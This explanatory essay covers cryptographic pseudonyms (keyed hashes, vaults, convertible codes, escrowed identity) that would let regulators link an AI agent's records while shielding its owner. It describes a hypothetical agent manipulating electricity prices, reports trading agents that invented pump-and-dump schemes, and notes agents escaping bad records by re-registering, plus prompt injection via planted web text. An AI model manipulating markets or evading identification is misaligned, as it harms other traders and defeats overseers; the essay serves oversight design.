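# Linking AI Agents' Records Across Regulators by Pseudonym, and the Risk of Re-identification

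## Why overseers would follow an AI agent by a code instead of a name

Linking AI agents' records by pseudonym is a way for several regulators to follow what one AI agent does across their separate fields without learning whom it works for. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or services for a person or organisation, called its principal. An overseer is a regulator or other body with the right to examine agents' records in some field, such as securities trading or electricity supply. That field is the overseer's domain. Each record carries a pseudonym instead of a name, which is a code that stands for the agent or the principal.

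Linkage means establishing that records in two places concern the same agent or principal. Opening means using legitimate authority to recover the name behind a pseudonym. Re-identification means working out the principal's name without that authority, usually from what the records contain. Overseers want linkage routinely and opening only occasionally, but the more records they link, the easier re-identification becomes.

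### One agent, three overseers

A hypothetical sole trader (a self-employed person who runs a business without forming a company) owns a small foundry with electric furnaces and a gas generator. The owner uses an AI agent to trade electricity futures (contracts that set a price now for power delivered later), schedule the furnaces, and post public notices of upcoming generator outages.

On Monday the agent buys thinly traded regional futures for the following week. On Tuesday it moves that week's melting from the night into the evening peak, which raises the grid operator's published demand forecast. On Wednesday it posts a notice that the generator will be down all week. Traders now expect more demand and less supply, and the price rises. The agent sells on Thursday. On Friday it moves the melting back to the night and withdraws the notice.

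The futures regulator has a record of a purchase and a profitable sale. The electricity regulator has a furnace schedule that changed twice, and the body that runs the outage register has a notice and a correction. None of these records is unusual by itself. In a single timeline, though, the first schedule change and the outage notice, which both raised the price, fall between the purchase and the sale, and both are reversed once the agent has sold.

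Even then, the joined record is only a reason to ask questions. A foundry that expects to use more power and generate less has a good reason to buy futures, because they protect it against a higher bill. The sale on Thursday looks wrong, because a firm guarding against next week's prices would have kept the futures. But even the sale would make sense if a customer had cancelled a large order that morning. Several weeks of the same pattern would be harder to explain.

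An AI agent's owner may not know about its misconduct. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, cites a 2025 paper by David Byrd in which agents trained to trade stocks arrived at pump-and-dump schemes (buying a stock, driving up its price, then selling out) that no human had asked for. An overseer that looked only for wrongful instructions from principals would miss such conduct.

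To notice the pattern, an overseer has to know that the three records concern the same agent, but not whose agent it is. The name becomes necessary when someone decides to ask questions, freeze an account or bring a case. Most of the records that overseers would link presumably belong to people who have done nothing wrong, yet they still reveal a lot about them. The furnace schedule shows how much work the foundry has and when the owner goes on holiday, and the trading account shows how much money the owner can put at risk. For a sole trader, confidential information about the business is largely personal information too.

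### Why existing identifiers do not join the records

Each of the three services already has some way of recognising the agent. A common one is OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise software to use an account without handing over the password. The service issues the software a token, a string to present with each request. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that each token belongs to one service, and that it cannot link an agent's activity across counterparties or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The foundry agent would hold separate tokens for the futures exchange, the grid operator and the outage register, and nothing in one would match anything in the others. IP addresses, the numbers that route internet traffic, are a poor substitute because they can change and several users can share one.

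They propose an agent ID, which would contain at least a unique identifier for one running agent and could also hold other information, such as safety certificates. They expect it to help counterparties check an agent's credentials and to let someone act against one misbehaving agent, much as an operating system can restrict a single running program by its process number. The use closest to the foundry case is investigating incidents that cross platforms, where one agent harms several counterparties or divides a harmful task among sub-agents. Governments have also begun to plan IDs for agents.

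The argument rests on imagined uses, and an earlier paper with the same lead author, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), claims only a modest benefit. It describes a user whose agent places scam calls through several sub-agents run by different companies. The telephone provider logs each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might instead trace IP addresses through internet providers, so IDs would save time but might not let the police do anything they couldn't do before.

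The case for IDs is stronger for the foundry than for the scam. Scam victims complain, and the complaint starts the tracing. The traders who bought from the foundry agent on Thursday paid too much but have no reason to suspect it, so nobody would start tracing until the records had been joined. Joining them requires every service to have logged the agent's ID, because regulators get the ID from the services' records and have no dealings with the agent. If the outage register does not ask for IDs, the timeline will have no entry for Wednesday.

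### What counts as one agent

The word "agent" can refer to anything from a single session to every AI system a person uses, though people speak of an agent as one thing, like an employee. What a code links depends on the definition used.

| The code stands for | What overseers can join | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A running instance | Acts within one session | The agent buys in Monday's session and posts the notice in Wednesday's, under a new code |
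| A deployment: one configured agent that keeps working for a principal | The whole week | The owner sets up a second deployment that only trades |
| A fleet: all the agents of one principal | Everything that any of the owner's agents does | The code has become a pseudonym for the owner |
| An agent together with its sub-agents | Acts that the agent hands to helpers | A helper that another company runs carries no link back |
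| An agent before and after a model update | Conduct on both sides of the update | The updated copy gets a new code and the history stops |

Chan and colleagues (2024) define an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. That unit is too small for an overseer unless the IDs are linked, and they suggest ways to link them. A session that a user saves and reloads would keep its ID. An agent that creates others would pass on a link to its own ID, so that an investigator could trace a descendant back to its ancestor. They admit that a user can easily avoid these links by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand. The deployer, the company that runs the system, could look for such copying by comparing what its users type in different sessions, but Chan and colleagues think this more invasive measure may suit only high-stakes domains.

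Updates are a harder case. In the same proposal, an ID has one part for the system and one for the instance, and the system part changes when the underlying model does. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent whose model, instructions and memory change over time to the Ship of Theseus, a philosophical puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and they find no settled point at which the old agent ends. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a record of the human who delegated authority. They include the model because otherwise an attacker could earn a good reputation under one identity and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

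An overseer looking for manipulation doesn't need to decide whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent. If the foundry agent's model changes on Tuesday night, the futures it bought on Monday are still in the same account, and the same owner stands to profit. For this purpose, it is sensible to keep the same code and record the model version beside it, which also documents any change of model.

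The choice between a code for each agent and a code for the owner's whole fleet is harder. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's acts to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart as agents with goals of their own. A fleet code serves the thin purpose, and it is better at catching manipulation because it is much harder to evade. If the owner gave the three jobs to three separate agents, codes for individual agents would not link them, and Arbel and colleagues note that starting a new instance is vastly easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a sham company. But a fleet code also collects more about people who have manipulated nothing, because it gathers into one file whatever a person's agents do, including the agent that books medical appointments.

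### Accountability against privacy

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, states that the traceability required for audits also permits tracking across domains. Such tracking can produce comprehensive and possibly sensitive profiles of behaviour.

Services often log an AI agent's request as if the user had made it, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. In the paper, South recommends credentials that contain two identifiers, one for the human who delegated the authority and one for the agent that used it. Each log entry then shows who authorised an act and which agent instance performed it. This makes responsibility much clearer, but it also puts that person's identifier beside every act. Using a pseudonym as the identifier keeps the structure of the log and removes the name.

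Profiles of agents carry a further danger that profiles of people do not. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that leaked logs of agents' activity could help attackers pick out valuable targets. An attacker who learns which websites an agent often visits could also plant instructions there for the agent to read and obey, which is known as prompt injection. A thief with the foundry's file might then not only learn about its trading but gain some control over it.

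South points to cryptographic techniques that could let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has permission to see medical data, without revealing its identity, but acknowledges that fitting them to existing standards and regulation is still a significant challenge. These techniques would help with access but would do less for the futures regulator, because proof that the foundry agent may trade contains no information about outage notices, and if nobody can connect one proof with the next, the three records stay unlinked. Overseers need some controlled linkage, which is harder to specify than full traceability or none.

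One safeguard is to use a different code in each domain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for another purpose. An assistant would hold one credential for work and another for private life, each with its own permissions, so a service could refuse an attempt to fill in a personal form from work documents. Likewise, the futures regulator could record the foundry agent under one pseudonym, and the outage register could list it under another. A thief who stole both sets of files could not match them by code, and the two overseers would need someone with the power to link the codes to do it for them.

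### Who holds which power

Such an arrangement involves four separate powers: creating a code, linking codes across domains, reading the linked records, and recovering the name behind a code. A registration office might create the foundry agent's codes. A matching service might receive the codes without the trades or schedules and report which ones belong to the same agent. An analyst at the futures regulator might read the week's linked records under a case number, and a court might decide whether the registration office must disclose the owner's name.

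Separating these powers limits what any one body can learn. The matching service learns only which codes correspond, and the analyst can read what the agents did without learning their names. A body that can both link and read records has much more power, because it can build a profile of every agent in the system without opening any codes. The power to create codes also tends to come with the power to open them, since an office that issues codes normally knows which agent received each one.

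Ramil and colleagues doubt that a central office suits agents, because agents fork, multiply and disappear at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another and share no registrar. They would instead derive each identifier from a cryptographic key that its holder controls. No single office would then control who creates identifiers, but one principal could create many, and overseers would have to rely on the record of delegation to link them.

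Chan and colleagues stress that tying an agent to a legal identity need not make the identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, as internet providers release customer information in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request it and under what conditions. The 2024 paper also warns that a body that has obtained a user's identity can pass it on, and that an overreaching government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind a system. If only an organisation's rules keep these powers separate, a change to the rules can end the separation.

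### Two ways for a pseudonym to fail

The first way to identify a principal is to reverse the code. Someone might recompute it from a list of likely names, steal the secret used to produce it, or obtain the table that matches codes to principals. Chan and colleagues give the example of a deployer's internal database linking IDs to user accounts, which attackers could reach through a security flaw.

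The other way is to identify the principal from the contents of the records, without attacking the code. The same paper notes that timestamps and details of an agent's activities, like those in incident reports, could help a third party identify its user. In the foundry's case, the outage notice was public. Anyone holding the linked file can search the register for a notice that appeared on that Wednesday and disappeared on the Friday, find the generator's location, and look up who runs a foundry there. The register is auxiliary data here, meaning outside information that an attacker compares with pseudonymous records.

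Before the records are linked, the futures trades could belong to anyone active in that contract, a group called the anonymity set. Once a shared code connects the trades to the notice, that set may shrink to one person, exposing the owner's name and trading history. A longer key or a better-guarded table would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need access to the key or the table.

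## Making the codes: keyed hashing and tokenization

Whoever makes the foundry agent's codes starts from an existing identifier, such as the agent's register number or the owner's tax number. The identifier must always get the same code, or the agent's records cannot be linked. Nobody without authority should be able to recover the identifier from the code. Hashing computes the code from the identifier, while tokenization picks a code at random and records which identifier it stands for.

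### Plain hashes and guessing

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the code alone. The futures exchange and the outage register could each hash the agent's number without consulting each other and get the same code, provided they write the number identically. A stray hyphen would produce an entirely different code and break the link.

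An attacker who can list every possible input can hash them all and look up each stolen code in the results. If the code is made from the owner's nine-digit tax number, there are only a billion possible inputs, and a single modern graphics card can hash them all within a second. In *ScrambleDB*, a paper on coding data that arrives from many sources, Lehmann (2019) points out that every method without a secret key has this weakness, because identifying information has too few possible values. She notes that companies already reverse hashed email addresses for 4 cents each. The same attack revealed taxi numbers that New York City had hashed.

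A longer identifier helps only if the attacker cannot get a list of the identifiers in use. If a registration office gave every agent a random 128-bit number, nobody could try all the possible values. But if the office publishes its register, an attacker only has to hash the numbers on it, which takes two thousandths of a second for two million agents.

Some systems add a salt, a random value hashed together with the identifier. This makes lists prepared in advance useless, but every service that codes the agent has to use the same salt, and an attacker who learns it can make a new list. Others use a deliberately slow hash function. At a tenth of a second per guess, one processor would need about three years to get through the billion tax numbers, but little more than two days to get through the register. A secret salt does stop the attack, but it is in effect a key.

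### Adding a secret key

The usual way to combine a key with a hash is HMAC. Krawczyk (1997), in *HMAC*, specified it for a different job, which was to let two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message between them. The same calculation makes pseudonyms:

pseudonym = HMAC(key, identifier)

HMAC mixes the key with the identifier and hashes the result, then mixes the key with that hash and hashes again. The second round protects against a weakness in hashing the key followed by the identifier just once. With SHA-256 and many similar functions, someone who has seen a code made that way can compute the code of certain longer inputs that begin the same way, without knowing the key.

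A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief who has the coded records and the public register, but not the key, can't test guesses about which agent a code stands for. Someone who has the key can code the whole register within a few thousandths of a second and match each code to its agent, so to them the records are as exposed as under a plain hash. The protection depends on who holds the key and how well they guard it.

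Reversing a code reveals the identifier it was made from. If that was the owner's tax number, the attacker learns who the owner is. If it was the agent's register number, the attacker still has to find out who owns the agent, which is easy when the register lists owners and harder when the registration office keeps their names confidential. This is a reason to make codes from agents' register numbers instead of owners' tax numbers. Where an overseer wants one code for an owner's whole fleet, the office could assign the fleet a random number and make the code from that.

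### One shared key or one key per domain

If all three services use the same key, the foundry agent has the same code in the futures records, the electricity records and the outage register. The audit trail of US securities trades likewise gives each customer one code across all brokers. Anyone who holds two of the three services' files can join them without the key. This helps an overseer who wants to search for suspicious patterns every night, but it also means that a thief who steals two files can link the records in them.

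A shared key is also hard to protect, because every source that makes codes needs a copy. Lehmann warns that a break-in at any one source makes the coding useless everywhere. The usual alternative is a central service that keeps the key and makes everyone's codes, but in most such systems the sources have to send it the original identifiers. The service can then recognise individual users and follow their activity across sources.

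A separate key for each domain gives the agent a different code in each, so holding two files is no longer enough to join them. Only someone who holds both keys and a list of agents can link the codes. To find a suspicious futures trader's code in the outage register, the key holder computes the futures code of each registered agent until one matches, then computes that agent's code for the outage register. This search uses the same method as the guessing attack and is quick, but the key holder learns which agent is under suspicion.

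An office can store one master key and derive each domain's key from it, for instance by computing HMAC(master key, "futures"). With that derived key, the futures exchange can make codes for its own domain, but it cannot work out the master key or the outage register's key.

*bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) describes the slightly different method Austria uses to give each resident a separate code in each sector of government. A central authority encrypts the resident's registration number with a secret key, then hashes the result with a public label for the sector. The authority uses the same key for every sector, so it has to make all the codes itself. Krenn and colleagues observe that nobody has published a formal proof of the method's security, although it seems sound.

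Letting the holder of an identity compute the codes would reduce the central office's work. Austria's older citizen card allowed this because it contained the encrypted number, from which citizens could derive their own codes. But a service that received such a code could not tell it from a random string. An AI agent with the same freedom could give itself a new code whenever its old record counted against it.

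Krenn and colleagues solve this by attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the service verify that the code is genuine without learning the secret behind it. On an ordinary laptop processor, making the code and its proof took about 5 milliseconds, and checking them took about 8. That would be slow for a trading agent if it had to do this with every order, but one proof at the start of a session should be enough. Their design also lets the central authority give chosen services a key that makes codes only within their own domain.

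### Stolen and replaced keys

A thief who takes the shared key and has the register can reverse every code in every domain, including codes in old records. A thief who takes only the futures exchange's key can reverse only the codes in the futures records. A stolen master key is as dangerous as a stolen shared key. Many organisations therefore keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that computes with a key but never releases it. An intruder who controls a computer connected to the module can't copy the key, but can send identifiers to the module and collect the codes. Limiting the number of requests makes this slower and easier to notice.

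Replacing a key protects new records from whoever stole the old one, but not the records the thief has already copied. It also gives every agent a new code. If the foundry agent buys futures on 30 December and sells them on 2 January, changing the key on New Year's Day would put the purchase and the sale under different codes. The office could keep the old key to link the two codes, but then that key could still be stolen. It could instead recode the old records, but with HMAC it needs the list of identifiers.

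Krenn and colleagues note that the Austrian architecture makes no provision for replacing keys, and their own design does not include it either. They do sketch how to add it, by making each user's secret depend partly on the current time period. (Some systems also change codes on a schedule for the sake of privacy, so that no single code collects too much.)

### Codes that a converter can translate

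When each domain has its own key, the office that links two records must learn which agent they concern. Camenisch and Lehmann aimed to avoid this in *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms* (2017, much revised from a 2015 paper). They object that earlier systems required complete trust in the central authority, which could return false translations or exploit what it learned from the requests. In their scheme, a central converter can turn one domain's code directly into another's.

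In simplified form, the code is

P = H(id)^x

where H turns the identifier into a number and x is a secret exponent that differs from domain to domain. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing by the prime after each step and keeping only the remainder.

A toy version uses the prime 23. Suppose the foundry agent's identifier hashes to 4. The powers of 4 modulo 23 cycle through eleven values (4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6, 1), which form a subgroup of order 11. Exponents can therefore be reduced modulo 11.

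The futures regulator is domain A, with the secret exponent x_A = 3. The agent's code there is 18, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 23. The outage register is domain B, with x_B = 5, and the agent's code there is 12, the remainder when 4⁵ = 1,024 is divided by 23. The converter turns the first code into the second by raising it to the 9th power, which changes the exponent from 3 to 5 because 3 × 9 = 27 leaves 5 when divided by 11. The result, 18⁹, leaves 12 when divided by 23, so the converter gets the second code without using the 4 or a list of agents.

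Anyone could break the toy version by trying all eleven exponents. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer. Lehmann proves that, under a standard assumption about such groups, the codes look random to anyone without the exponents. A large quantum computer would break that assumption. An attacker who had one and knew a single agent's code could recover the exponent for the whole domain, then test every other agent on the register. Krenn and colleagues, whose codes rest on similar mathematics, leave a quantum-resistant version to future work. HMAC is safer in this respect for records that overseers keep for decades.

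Convertible codes are also easier to renew. If the futures regulator's exponent changes from 3 to 7, the converter supplies the power 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Raising each stored code to that power updates the file without anyone needing the identifiers. The agent's 18 becomes 8, the same remainder that 4⁷ leaves. Someone has to destroy the 6 afterwards, because a thief who had both it and an old copy of the file could match old codes with new ones.

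### What the converter learns

In this basic version, the converter sees that 18 in the futures records and 12 in the outage register stand for the same agent. After enough requests, it has a table of matching codes and a history of which overseer asked about which code and when. It doesn't receive the agent's identifier, but if it has the register of agents' identifiers, it can find the right one by raising the hash of each to the power 3 and looking for 18.

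Blinding hides the codes from the converter during translation. The scheme uses ElGamal encryption, which allows certain calculations on a number while it stays encrypted. In the toy version, everyone agrees on the base 16. The outage register chooses a private number, 2, and publishes 16² = 3 as its public key.

1. The futures regulator picks a throwaway number, 10. It sends the converter 16¹⁰ = 13, together with its code multiplied by a mask: 18 × 3¹⁰ = 6.
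2. The converter raises both numbers to the power 9, which gives 3 and 16, and passes them to the outage register.
3. The outage register raises the 3 to the power of its private number, which gives the new mask, 9. It divides 16 by 9 and gets 12, because 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16.

The outage register now has its own code for the agent and can look up the notice. The converter has handled only the numbers 13 and 6, and the same request would look different next time because it would use a new throwaway number. Whoever runs the converter can still see that the futures regulator asked for a translation for the outage register, when it asked, and how many codes the request covered.

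A badly formed request could defeat the blinding. If the futures regulator used 0 as the throwaway number, it would send 1 and 18, and the converter would produce 1 and 12. If the regulator could see that reply, it could read the outage register's code, 12, directly. *Polymorphic Encryption and Pseudonymisation of IP Network Flows* (2019) describes a similar design for internet traffic logs, in which the translating party prevents this by mixing fresh randomness into every request. This also makes it harder to match requests with replies.

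How much the converter knows also depends on who creates the codes. Lehmann's slides on these systems, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, explain that the converter in the 2015 scheme knows the identifiers when it creates the codes, and only the translation is blind. A second scheme from 2017 blinds both steps. In the slides, a keyed function also replaces the plain hash H, so someone who stole a domain's exponent would also need that function's key to test guesses.

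*PAN-DOMAIN* (2021) applies the 2017 scheme to COVID-19 tests. The testing centre knows each patient only by a code. When a test is positive, the centre asks the converter to translate the code into the health authority's domain. The two bodies can then discuss the same patient without sharing an identifier, and the converter does not learn who the patient is.

Blinding can't protect the codes from a converter that obtains an overseer's file. The converter holds the exponents, so it can compute the code for every agent in the register and look for it in the file. Lehmann considers this unavoidable for any repeatable code once someone has both the key and the output. The converter and the overseers should therefore be separate organisations, each with its own staff and computers.

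Hiding agents' identities from the converter also makes it harder to oversee the regulators, because a converter that can't see which agent a request concerns can't tell whether the request is justified. In *ScrambleDB*, the converter has to approve each request and can see how many rows and what kinds of data it covers. It could, for example, limit each investigation to a hundred agents, but it couldn't check whether those agents were under suspicion.

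Under the 2015 scheme, people whose records moved between databases could no longer find out from the converter where their data had gone, because it did not have that information. *Privacy-Preserving User-Auditable Pseudonym Systems* (Camenisch and Lehmann, 2017) restores this ability by having the converter create, for each translation, a log entry that only the person concerned can read. The foundry's owner, for example, could see that the futures regulator had requested outage records. This would warn an owner who was manipulating prices, so an overseer would presumably want to delay such entries while an investigation was open.

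These schemes are probably fast enough. Lehmann's slides report that one translation takes each party about 50 milliseconds of computing. Translating two million agents' codes would therefore take each party about 28 hours on one processor, and the work could be split across many processors.

### Codes for a single investigation

Translation can link more records than intended. Lehmann's slides show an insurer receiving invoices from a doctor and a hospital, all translated into the insurer's own code for the patient, so it can combine them. A futures regulator that received electricity records in one case and outage notices in another could do the same, because both would arrive under its permanent code for the foundry agent. Over time, it would build the full profile that separate domains were supposed to prevent.

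*ScrambleDB* gives each join its own temporary code. An analyst investigating the foundry's week would receive the three sets of records under a code used nowhere else. An analyst on another case would receive the same agent's records under a different code, so the two could not combine their files by comparing codes.

Lehmann goes further and splits each stored table into separate columns, with different codes for each. A trade's contract, quantity and time would be stored under unrelated codes until the converter approved a join. This would work well for medical researchers who need a few columns for one study, but badly for market surveillance, which depends on searching everyone's records for patterns that nobody has reported yet. A futures regulator would have to request a join of nearly everything each night, and the results would be as sensitive as an ordinary linked database. Temporary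 codes would be more useful to the regulator later, when an analyst passes a suspicious pattern to investigators or outside experts.

### Tokens and the vault

Tokenization involves no calculation from the identifier. A token in this sense is a randomly chosen substitute, not an OAuth token. A protected table called a vault records which token belongs to which identifier. With one token for each domain, the foundry agent's entries might look like this:

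| Identifier | Domain | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 5170 | Futures | K7QD20MX |
| Agent 5170 | Electricity | 9RTBW4HC |
| Agent 5170 | Outage register | E3ZV81PN |

When the agent first trades, the futures exchange sends the agent's number to the vault. The vault checks that the exchange has permission, finds no entry for this agent in the futures domain, picks a token at random, stores it and sends it back. For later trades, the vault returns the same token. The exchange can then report the trades to the regulator under the token K7QD20MX.

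An attacker who steals the futures records cannot test a guess, even with the complete register of agents and unlimited computing power, because the token has no mathematical connection with the number 5170. To link records across two domains, someone has to query the vault, and the vault's operator can log or refuse each request.

The vault's weakness is that a thief who copied it could link and reverse every token it lists. A vault covering two million agents in three domains would have six million rows, which at 100 bytes each would fit on a memory stick. Encrypting the identifiers in the vault helps, but the operator must then protect the key too. Backups need the same protection as the original.

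The vault also has to be available whenever a new agent appears. A large system would keep copies in several places, and these have to stay synchronized. If the foundry agent opened two futures accounts at the same moment, and two copies of the vault each gave it a new token, the regulator would see two agents instead of one.

One advantage of a vault is that the operator can permanently cut the link between a token and an agent by deleting one row and its backups. A keyed hash doesn't allow this for a single agent, because anyone with the key and the agent's number can compute the code again. The operator of a vault can also replace one compromised token without changing the others, whereas a new key changes every agent's code.

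### How payment cards got a common code back

The card industry has used tokens on a large scale, and its experience shows how strong the demand for linkage can be. A payment token replaces the card number, which the industry calls the primary account number. One account may have many tokens, because each may work only on a particular device, at one merchant or for one type of transaction, according to EMVCo (2016), which maintains the technical standards for card payments. A thief who steals a token restricted to one shop has little use for it elsewhere.

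But shops and banks had relied on the card number to recognise customers, so someone who paid by card one day and by phone the next now looked like two people. The Secure Technology Alliance (2018), an industry association, describes the difficulties this caused for loyalty schemes and customer service, which had used the number to find a customer's account.

In 2016, EMVCo introduced the Payment Account Reference, an additional code shared by an account's card number and all of the account's tokens. It lets a shop or bank connect the account's payments without seeing the card number. In *Is Payment Account Reference (PAR) as defined by EMVCo considered PCI Account Data?*, a note for companies that handle card data, the PCI Security Standards Council adds that nobody can start a payment with the code and that it stays the same when a new card number replaces an old one. An agent's code could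 likewise stay the same when the agent's underlying model changes.

EMVCo's listed purposes include fraud screening and monitoring for money laundering, which are close to what an overseer of AI agents would want. Visa's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry*, a fact sheet about its service for looking up references, offers companies "a complete picture of cardholder spending". The reference protects the money in the account, since a thief can't spend with it, but it protects the cardholder's privacy much less, because any two companies that store the reference can match their customers.

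The lookup service also allows a form of guessing. Mastercard's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* lets registered merchants and payment companies submit a card number and receive its reference. A merchant with a list of card numbers could therefore look up the reference for each one, but only as fast as Mastercard permits, and Mastercard could see the requests.

Overseers who gave the foundry agent a separate token in each domain might soon miss being able to link its records, as the shops did. If they then added a common reference to every record, anyone with files from two domains could match them, just as if the agent had a single code. They could avoid this by keeping the common reference in the vault and releasing it only for particular investigations.

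### The methods compared

In this table, "reverse" means recovering the identifier behind a code, and "a list" means a list of possible identifiers, such as a public register of agents. The table covers only what the codes make possible, not what someone could learn from the contents of the records.

| Method | Who can link two domains | Who can reverse a code | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
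| Plain hash | Anyone with both files | Anyone with a list | Stolen files can be joined, and the thief can identify every agent on the list |
| HMAC, one shared key | Anyone with both files | A key holder with a list | Stolen files can be joined; a stolen key reverses the codes in every domain |
| HMAC, one key per domain | A holder of both keys with a list | A holder of that domain's key with a list | Stolen files stay separate; a stolen domain key reverses one domain's codes |
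| Convertible codes, not blinded | The converter | The converter with a list | Stolen files stay separate; the converter's exponents join them and, with a list, can reverse them; its logs show which codes match |
| Convertible codes, blinded | Overseers, with the converter's help for each request | The converter with a list, if it also obtains the codes | As above, except that the converter's logs contain no readable codes |
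| Vault, one token per domain | The vault's operator | The vault's operator | Stolen files stay separate; a stolen vault joins and reverses everything it lists |
| Tokens with a common reference | Anyone with both files | The issuer of the reference, or someone with a list and access to the lookup service | Stolen files can be joined; a stolen lookup table reverses them |

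## Escrowed identity: cryptography that lets a name be recovered

With keyed hashes and vaults, the office that makes a code can usually reverse it. Escrowed identity gives that power to a separate body, called the opener. The foundry agent would send the futures exchange an encrypted copy of its owner's identity, with a proof that the copy is genuine. The exchange could not read the identity but would know that the opener could.

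### From group signatures to identity escrow

A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which normally identifies the signer. In a group signature, the public key belongs to a group. Outsiders can verify that some member signed, but only the group's manager can find out which one, by opening the signature. If all registered agents formed one group, the futures exchange could check that an order came from a registered agent without learning whose it was.

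*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) credits the idea of group signatures to David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst, who published it in 1991. Later work made the idea practical for large groups. *A Group Signature Scheme Based on an RSA-Variant* (Camenisch, 1998) kept the public key and the signatures the same length however many members joined. Boneh and colleagues reduced a signature to about the size of an ordinary signature made with RSA, a common cryptographic method.

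Kilian and Petrank, in *Identity Escrow* (1998), applied the idea to controlling access. A parking garage needs to know that a driver may enter, but normally doesn't need to know who the driver is. If someone commits a murder there, the police have a reason to ask who was inside. Kilian and Petrank propose that drivers prove they hold a valid pass and hand over an identity that only an escrow agent can read. They argue that this may increase privacy, because many systems demand full identification at the entrance in case something goes wrong later.

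In a group signature scheme, the manager both admits members and opens signatures. Kilian and Petrank separate these jobs, using a scheme by Jan Camenisch and Markus Stadler. Each member registers a number with the issuer, and every signature contains an encrypted copy of that number. The escrow agent can decrypt the number, but only the issuer knows whose it is, so neither can name the signer alone. Opening therefore fails if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists. Kilian and Petrank suggest that the issuer could regularly send its list to the escrow agent, but add that some users may welcome the extra protection.

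They also describe a slower scheme in which the escrow agent needs no contact with the issuer until someone requests an opening, but its basic form lets the issuer impersonate users. They argue for the security of all their practical schemes "purely heuristically", without proofs.

### One scheme from enrolment to opening

Anonymous credentials extend the idea from one entrance to many organisations. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes a system in which each organisation knows a user by a different pseudonym. A user can show one organisation a credential from another without revealing the pseudonym she used to get it. The following steps show, in slightly simplified form, how the foundry agent would use the system.

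1. To enrol, the owner's software picks a secret number x and computes Y = g^x, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The registration office checks the owner's name, files it beside Y and issues a credential. It never sees x.
2. To register with the futures exchange, the agent gives it a tag, P = a^x b^s. The exchange publishes a and b, while s is a random number that only the agent knows. The agent also proves that it has a credential from the registration office for the same x. The exchange sees P and the proof, but not Y or the owner's name.
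3. To sign an order, the agent proves that it knows the secrets behind P, in a form that also covers the text of the order. It encrypts Y with the opener's public key and proves that the encrypted value belongs to the same x.
4. To check the order, the exchange needs only public keys. It sees the order, the tag and an encrypted identity that looks different every time.
5. To open the record, the exchange sends the encrypted identity to the opener, who decrypts Y. The registration office then looks up Y and finds the name. The opener does not need to know the name, and the office does not need to see the order.

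A credential is a pair of numbers, c and e, for which c^e equals the user's tag times a public number, modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone can check this equation, but only the issuer, who knows the primes, can compute c. The agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has such a pair without revealing it, so two uses of the same credential share nothing an observer could match.

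This small example of encryption and opening uses arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 2. The opener's secret is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. The owner's secret is 6, so Y is 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The agent picks a throwaway number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16 together with 18 × 8⁴, which leaves 13. The opener computes 16³, which leaves 2, and divides 13 by 2 to get 18, because 2 × 18 = 36 leaves 13. The registration office then finds the owner's name listed next to 18.

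The agent and the exchange also agree on written conditions for opening the record. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya tie these conditions to the encrypted identity, so the opener would notice if anyone later substituted more permissive ones. But the opener can decrypt Y with one division whether or not the conditions are met, so the conditions restrain only an honest opener.

With a 1,024-bit n, which is shorter than current practice recommends, a pseudonym and its credential take about 4,000 bits. In the basic system without opening, proving possession of a credential requires each side to raise a large number to a large power about 22 times. A fast trading agent would again do this only once per session.

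### One stable code per domain

All the foundry agent's orders at the futures exchange carry the same tag, so the futures regulator can link them. The outage register holds a different tag with a different random s, and nobody can match the two, even by combining both files. But the agent could also register twice at the exchange. The second tag would contain a new s and look like a newcomer's, so the agent could escape a bad record.

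*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents one solution, a credential that lets a user authenticate anonymously at most n times in each period. If the exchange required such a credential for registration and set n to one, an agent could get only one pseudonym per period, though it could still start afresh in the next.

A permanent solution is to remove the randomness from the code. The agent computes

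code = h^x

where h is a number derived from the domain's name by hashing, and proves that x is the secret in its credential. The agent then has exactly one possible code in each domain. This reverses the convertible codes described earlier, in which the agent supplied the base and the domain supplied the secret exponent.

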